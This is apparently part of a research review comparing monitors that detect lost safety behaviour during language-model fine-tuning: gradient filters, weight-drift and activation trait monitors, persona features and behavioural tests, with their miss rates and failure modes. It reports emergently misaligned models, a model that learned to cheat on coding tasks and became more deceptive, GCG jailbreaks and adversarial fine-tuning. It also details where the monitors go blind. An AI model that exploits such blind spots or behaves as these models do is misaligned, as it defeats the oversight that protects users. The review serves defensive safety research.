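In its first test, on emergent misalignment, one gradient-based detector scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching examples of secure code. Each score was the similarity between the example's gradient and the gradients of harmful answers that a misaligned model had given to questions unrelated to code. The scores separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.604 in a Qwen model and 0.865 in a Mistral model.

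If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a threshold that flags 5% of the secure examples would catch about 10% of the insecure ones in Qwen and 47% in Mistral. Averaging scores over a dataset would make the groups easier to tell apart. In Qwen, the average score of 100 insecure examples would be about 3.7 standard errors above that of 100 secure ones. But if only ten of the 100 were insecure, the difference would shrink to about 0.4 standard errors, which is too small to notice.

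Both AUCs come from models that were already misaligned, and those same models wrote the harmful answers used as a reference. The test shows that gradients link the training data to the later behavior, but not that a company could have found this link before training.

In a second test, closer to practical use, Reddy and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights to score all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, by their similarity to 43,469 unsafe answers. They removed the 20% most similar and called the rest SafeTulu. They then fine-tuned three larger models and attacked them with GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to each harmful request. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, averaged over three training runs.

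| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38 | 48 |
| 20% removed by a language model that read the examples | 47.3 | 39 | 46 |
| SafeTulu | 37 | 30 | 41 |

The gradient filter lowered the rate by 7 to 11 percentage points, which Reddy and colleagues report as a relative reduction of up to 22%. Reading the examples barely lowered the rate. SafeTulu also did better than He and colleagues' method on the same data. The models' scores on tests of math, coding and medicine mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

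The share of data the gradient filter removed varied from 7.9% to 19.4% across three math collections, while a text-based judge removed nearly the same share of each (15.4% to 15.6%). The filter removed more story problems and examples with failed Python runs, and kept more step-by-step algebra. Reddy and colleagues treat these patterns as hints, since they didn't retrain a model without each kind of example.

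More than a third of the attacks on the filtered Qwen model still succeeded, so filtering doesn't replace testing the trained model. The attack measures resistance to jailbreaks, and a model can refuse plain harmful requests while failing against optimized ones. These results support using gradient scores to lower the risk before training, but they don't show how well the same scores would detect a loss of safety during training.

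### Comparing the detectors

| Study | What the detector reads | When it ran | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | Drift, weighted by the Fisher matrix | After training | 7 datasets, 2 models | Separated most bad data in full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA |
| Paul | Singular values and directions of LoRA drift | After training | 11 test adapters, plus steering adapters | AUC of 1.00 in the main test, 0.00 on steering adapters |
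| Lee and colleagues | Spread of the singular values | After training | 75 benign runs, 14 repair failures | 4% false alarms, 79% misses |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Activations along the main drift directions | While the finished model was in use | 9 backdoor setups, 3 unlearned models | 67% to 100% of backdoor uses flagged, under 1% false alarms |
| Wang and colleagues | Update from one example | Before the run being assessed | 3 models, 2 datasets | Groups in the right order in 10 of 12 tests |
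| Reddy and colleagues | Gradient of one example | After training for insecure code, before it for Tulu 3 | 12,000 code examples, 939,343 Tulu 3 examples | AUC of 0.604 and 0.865; jailbreak success down by 7 to 11 points |

Detectors that measure total drift worked best when the training method stayed the same. The Overlap Score stopped working with LoRA, and Paul's classifier didn't transfer to steering adapters. Scores for individual examples transferred better between models and from LoRA to full fine-tuning. One likely reason is that filtering requires only a ranking, which still works if every score shifts when the model changes, while an alarm with a fixed threshold would fail.

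The detectors that used a safety reference also did better than the one that looked only at the spread of the drift. But none of the six studies reports both a false alarm rate and a miss rate for the loss of refusal. WeightWatch's rates are for unusual inputs, and Lee and colleagues' rates are for a failed repair. A company needs both rates for benign and dangerous runs with the same training settings, and none of the studies reports them.

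None of the six studies ran an online subspace tracker as a safety alarm. Wang and colleagues came closest by projecting the drift onto fixed danger and safety vectors throughout training, but they set no threshold for raising an alarm. The studies therefore did not measure how many steps of warning a tracker would give before a model stopped refusing.

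## Comparison with activation monitors and behavioral tests

Instead of reading weight updates, a company can save checkpoints during training and read each one's activations on fixed prompts or have it answer test questions. Researchers have measured both the miss rate and the false alarm rate of one activation monitor during training, though for emergent misalignment rather than the loss of refusal. Nobody has yet measured both rates during training for a detector of update directions.

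### Seven directions in a model's activations

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues monitored four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights during LoRA fine-tuning. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions telling the model to show the trait and five telling it to do the opposite. They paired every instruction with 30 questions and recorded the activations at one middle layer just before the model answered. The trait's direction d is the average activation under the first five instructions minus the average under the opposite five, scaled to length 1.

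The directions stay fixed from then on. Every ten training steps, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts, such as a question about favorite music, and averages the activations into one vector h. The change in each trait is

(h_now − h_start) · d / ||h_start||.

If the average activation started with a length of 50 and has moved 4 units against the harmlessness direction, the harmlessness reading is −0.08.

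A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses the seven readings to estimate how often the model gives misaligned answers. The researchers fitted a separate forest for each model on 12 calibration runs. At every checkpoint of those runs, the model answered 72 open-ended questions and GPT-4o graded the answers. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimated rate exceeds 6%.

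The test used 36 new runs on three other datasets. Of their 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning the measured rate was above 6%. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and flagged five of the 251 safe checkpoints (2.0%). The 95% confidence intervals, which account for the similarity of checkpoints from the same run, have upper limits of 3.6% for misses and 4.4% for false alarms.

The grading leaves out refusals, and none of the 72 questions is a harmful request, so a model could start giving instructions for making bombs without any change in its measured rate. Nghiem and colleagues also compared the alarms with a broader test of 140 prompts, only 20 of which concern harmlessness, and the two agreed on 96.4% of checkpoints.

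The low miss rate also depended on how closely the calibration data resembled the test data. One calibration dataset contained bad medical advice, similar to the subtly wrong medical, legal and security advice in one test dataset. When the researchers left the bad medical advice out of calibration and tested on it instead, the monitor missed 85% of that dataset's dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

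Another test left harmful advice out of the calibration data. The monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the calibration data included a dataset that encourages reckless sports, and 68.0% when it didn't. Without that dataset, the Qwen and Gemma calibration runs never became dangerous. A random forest can't predict a rate higher than any in its training data, so the monitor could never raise an alarm for those two models. A company therefore has to deliberately produce misaligned models to calibrate this monitor, whereas a detector with a fixed refusal gradient needs only benign runs to set its threshold.

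### Comparison with the size of the weight change

Nghiem and colleagues tested monitors on the same task that measure the length of the LoRA weight change, either in total or layer by layer. The table shows miss and false alarm rates, in percent, on the same 468 checkpoints.

| What the monitor reads | Misses, random forest | False alarms, random forest | Misses, linear regression | False alarms, linear regression |
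|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8 | 2.0 | 16.6 | 21.1 |
| Total length of the weight change | 50.2 | 16.7 | 68.2 | 23.9 |
| Length of the weight change in each layer | 32.7 | 14.3 | 17.1 | 10.8 |

The seven traits did far better than either measure of length with random forests. With linear regression, however, the layer-by-layer lengths missed about as many dangerous checkpoints as the traits and gave half as many false alarms. The lengths therefore contained a good deal of information about misalignment, even without any directions.

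Neither weight-based monitor measured direction, so the comparison doesn't show whether update directions are useful. In activation space, the choice of directions mattered a lot. A random forest using only the length of the activation change missed 24.0% of dangerous checkpoints. One using seven random directions missed 43.9%, and one using seven unrelated traits, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9%. Well-chosen directions might help a weight monitor as much as they help an activation monitor, but this would have to be tested on the same runs.

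There is some evidence that the direction of weight updates could reveal a loss of safety behavior during fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein cite 2025 work by Fierro and Roger, who detected emergent misalignment during training from the cosine between weight updates and a misalignment direction. That evidence comes only from models with about 7 billion weights.

### The same prompts with safe and dangerous answers

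A monitor could score well by detecting any large change in a model. To rule this out, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on stories that endorse reckless sports and, separately, on safe stories that GPT-4o wrote for the same 1,000 prompts. The two runs in each pair used the same settings and differed only in the answers.

Models trained on the reckless stories gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, while those trained on the safe stories did so at most 0.5% of the time. Training on the safe stories also changed the activations substantially. In Llama, the change was 72% as large as after training on the reckless stories, but the monitor estimated a misalignment rate of 3.4%, compared with 16.3% for the reckless stories. The monitor therefore detected something about the content of the answers that the size of the change didn't reveal.

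Across all checkpoints in these runs, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. It did worse on Qwen, missing four of its eight dangerous checkpoints. All the missed checkpoints had measured misalignment rates between 6.06% and 8.33%. Four misaligned answers out of 66 would give a rate of 6.06%, and one fewer would have made that checkpoint safe by definition, so some of the misses may be errors in the behavioral test.

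Detectors that use update directions need the same control. The math problems and harmful answers that Ponkshe and colleagues compared differ in subject, length and format as well as in safety.

### Little advance warning

In the main test, 24 runs became dangerous. The monitor raised an alarm before the measured rate crossed 6% in four of them, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in the other four. The median lead was zero steps and the mean was 0.4. Checkpoints were ten steps apart in runs of about 125 steps, so a lead of zero means the alarm came within the same ten steps as the change in behavior.

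This result is unsurprising, because the random forest learned to estimate the current misalignment rate rather than a future one. A company could get more warning by lowering the alarm threshold, which would cause more false alarms, or by fitting the forest to the rate 20 steps later. Some runs showed signs of earlier change. On risky financial advice, the alarm came ten steps early on average for Llama and about three steps early for Qwen. All five false alarms also came from runs that later became dangerous.

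### Changes in the model or training method

When Nghiem and colleagues applied the monitors to full fine-tuning without recalibrating them, the two versions based on decision trees missed 21.5% and 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints, while false alarms stayed at or below 2.6%. The activations moved in much the same direction as under LoRA but covered most of the distance within ten steps instead of about 60. Lowering the threshold from 6% to 3.5% reduced the random forest's misses to 8.9%. The researchers found that threshold using the full fine-tuning test results, which a company wouldn't have in advance.

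Other changes had very different effects. The table gives the results without recalibration, except where stated.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Phi-4, with 14 billion weights | No misses, 7.4% false alarms |
| Qwen 2.5, with 14 billion weights | 100% misses, or 16.4% after recalibration |
| Reworded instructions for finding the trait directions | 8.8% misses instead of 1.8% |
| Starting model already misaligned | 100% misses |

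The last and most serious failure occurs when the starting model is already misaligned. The monitor measures change from that model, so further training may barely change the readings. Recalibration didn't fix this. At thresholds from 5% to 15%, the recalibrated monitor caught every dangerous checkpoint only by flagging every safe one too. A detector of update directions has the same weakness because it also measures change from the starting model. A company should therefore test the starting model's behavior before relying on either kind of monitor.

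Long runs caused false alarms because harmless changes accumulated. During 626 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a monitor that used only the main direction of movement flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, even though the models never became misaligned. The researchers then included the step number in the calculation and added a long benign run to the calibration data. The false alarm rate fell to zero for three models and to 2.8% for Gemma, and the monitor still caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice.

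### Persona vectors and persona features

A simpler activation monitor uses a single direction that represents a bad character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced these directions in 2025 and called them persona vectors. To build one for "evil", Nghiem and colleagues had each model write 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful answers, kept the coherent ones that showed the intended trait, and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other.

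On the 468 checkpoints, a linear regression using movement along this vector missed 3.7% of the dangerous ones and flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. A random forest reduced false alarms to 8.4% but raised misses to 14.7%. However, the choice of directions may matter more than the number, because a random forest using only the honesty and corrigibility directions missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, the same as with all seven traits.

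In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found their directions without choosing the traits beforehand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe activations as a combination of a few features, drawn here from a set of 2.1 million. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers.

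The strongest of the remaining features responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. Its average activity on 44 test prompts separated all the aligned models in the study from all the misaligned ones.

The researchers also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data. The feature's activity rose substantially when 5% of the examples were insecure code or incorrect health advice, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

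The feature gives a warning at a lower share of bad data than the behavioral test does, but the result doesn't show how many training steps of warning a company would get within one run. Each mixture produced a separate finished model, and the model trained on 5% bad data never failed the behavioral test. An alarm at 5% could therefore also be a false alarm. However, the feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive in other tests, which makes it more likely that the feature detects problems the behavioral test misses.

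Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew what misbehavior to look for, had prompts that reliably produced it, and compared models separated by only a short period of fine-tuning.

### Lost refusals with intact activations

A model's activations can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after the model has stopped refusing the harmful ones. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the original Llama model's activations, then applied it to copies damaged by harmful fine-tuning. The AUC was still 0.89 to 1.00, about as high as for the original. Base models with no safety training separated the prompts almost as well, so this ability is weak evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests.

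However, the scores had shifted. Across six models trained on 100 harmful examples, the classifier's accuracy at its original threshold was at most 60% in 49 of 72 measurements. The farther the scores had moved, the less accurate it was. For an activation monitor, measuring how far harmful prompts have moved can therefore be more informative than checking whether they remain separate from harmless ones.

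*When Safety Geometry Collapses* found a similar case after fine-tuning guard models, which screen requests for other models, on 2,000 Alpaca examples. WildGuard's refusal rate on only 20 test prompts fell from 35% to 5% (seven refusals to one), while the measured separation between harmful and harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. In Granite Guardian, another guard model, refusal fell from 85% to 0% and the separation fell to zero. But that model neither refused nor complied with any prompt, so it had probably stopped working altogether, which a company would notice without a safety monitor.

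### The cost of behavioral tests

Behavioral tests measure what the company cares about, but the model has to write answers and a judge has to grade them. For each checkpoint, Nghiem and colleagues used 72 answers of up to 600 tokens each, with two GPT-4o calls per answer. Testing all 13 checkpoints of a run takes 936 answers and 1,872 judge calls.

With LoRA, training on a token takes roughly twice as much computation as reading it. If training examples average 300 tokens, ten steps on batches of 16 take as much computation as reading 96,000 tokens. Writing the 72 answers could increase that by as much as 45%, not counting the computation for judging them. Reading 115 prompts of 40 tokens each would add about 5%, or less, because the monitor needs activations only from a middle layer.

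The activation monitor still requires behavioral testing, since each model's 12 calibration runs need about 11,000 graded answers. It reduces the total amount of testing only after roughly a dozen further runs with the same model and settings.

A small test is also imprecise. If a model's true misalignment rate is 6%, a test with 72 answers has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.6 points at the same rate. But running that many prompts at 13 checkpoints would require almost 24,000 answers per training run.

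### Disagreement between safety scorers

Adding more prompts to a behavioral test doesn't help if the scorers measure different things. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful prompts both by matching refusal phrases and with Llama Guard. The results differed for 9,653 answers (10.6%). In 92% of these cases, the answer contained no recognized refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe.

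The choice of scorer can reverse a trend. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Alpaca, the share of answers that Llama Guard rated harmful fell between the first and fifth passes over the data, but scores from a compliance judge rose overall. The choice of prompts had a similar effect. After training on math, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was less harmful than the original on one collection of prompts and more harmful on another.

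GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed more about whole models than about single answers when they graded the same answers from Nghiem and colleagues' 36 finished test models. Their agreement on single answers was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they agreed on whether each of the 36 models was dangerous or safe. Both judges received the same instructions, so this result doesn't rule out the larger disagreements that arise when one scorer looks for refusals and another looks for harm.

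Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model learns its task, then measure safety at those settings. Otherwise a defense can look safer simply because the model learned less. Their tests of Safe LoRA on science questions show the difference this makes for the same Llama model:

| Method and selection | Task accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
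|---|---|---|
| LoRA, most accurate version | 85.6 | 6.5 |
| Safe LoRA, safest version | 82.8 | 1.8 |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate version | 85.6 | 5.2 |

The safest version seems to remove nearly three quarters of the harmful answers, but the reduction is only about a fifth at equal accuracy. Similarly, a detector that stops a run early will usually leave a safer model, so its evaluation should also include how much of the task the model had learned.

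The researchers also recommend measuring whether the answers are coherent, because Llama Guard is unreliable on the single-letter answers that models give after training on multiple-choice questions. A company could rewrite the safety questions in the format of the customer's task, which would also make the test closer to how people will use the model.

### Stopping a run early

With frequent tests, a company could have stopped Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs before misalignment appeared, when the models had learned 93% of the task on average. But the best stopping point for Qwen3-235B was step 24 of 40 with one random seed and step 12 with another, and at step 12 the model had learned only 75% of the task. A company therefore can't reuse the stopping point from an earlier run, even with the same model and data.

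At each checkpoint, the researchers had the model complete 240 sentences three times and compared its scores with those of a second model trained on secure code. This let them separate emergent misalignment from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning. A customer's dataset usually has no safe counterpart, so a company would have to compare each checkpoint with the starting model and decide how much decline to accept.

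Early stopping worked much less well when the task itself was harmful. On reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after the models had learned 38.6% of the task on average, and no model could learn 90% of it without becoming misaligned. Tests also have to cover more than one behavior. Of 15 cases in which insecure code caused either misalignment or untruthful answers, only five involved both.

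When the data is benign, stopping fine-tuning at the first alarm might leave the model at its least safe point. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes over the data and then improved. It may be better to go back to an earlier checkpoint, or to continue and test again.

Another option is to repair the model with further fine-tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

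### What fine-tuning providers check

Providers publish only general descriptions of their checks. OpenAI says in *Safety checks*, a developer page available in June 2026, that it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. Microsoft's documentation from March 2025 is more detailed. Microsoft's service screens the training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. Neither of Microsoft's checks monitors the weights during training.

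Screening the data and testing the finished model can still miss attacks that use harmless-looking examples. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning with auditing agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) proposes having an AI agent with access to the training data investigate the job before deployment, and reports that such an agent can detect harmful fine-tuning. An alarm from a training monitor could help decide which jobs deserve this more thorough audit.

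Customers' complaints show why false alarms matter. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports that a dataset that had once produced a passing model later produced a failing one with the same seed and settings. A reply says that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer complains that OpenAI rejected training files as unsafe without explaining what was wrong. These are individual reports and don't establish an error rate. An alarm based on weight directions would be even harder to explain, since a customer could do little after being told that an update had moved along a refusal gradient.

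### Access, cost and failures compared

The cost estimates for activations and behavioral tests in this table are for the LoRA run described above, with a check every ten steps.

| | Update directions | Activations | Behavioral tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Gradients or weights during training | Activations at checkpoints | Answers from checkpoints or the finished model |
| Data needed | Reference directions and benign runs | Prompts for each trait, plus safe and dangerous runs with graded answers | Test prompts and a judge |
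| Added computation | About 1% or less | About 5%, plus calibration | Up to 45%, plus judging |
| Timing | Readings possible at every step, but no measured lead before refusal is lost | Median lead of zero steps for emergent misalignment | Detects a change only after it affects the answers |
| Known failures | Harmless tasks that use the same directions, harmful drift outside them, a change of training method | Unfamiliar kinds of bad data, a change of model or training method, a starting model that is already misaligned | Disagreement between scorers, incoherent answers, behavior that the prompts don't trigger |
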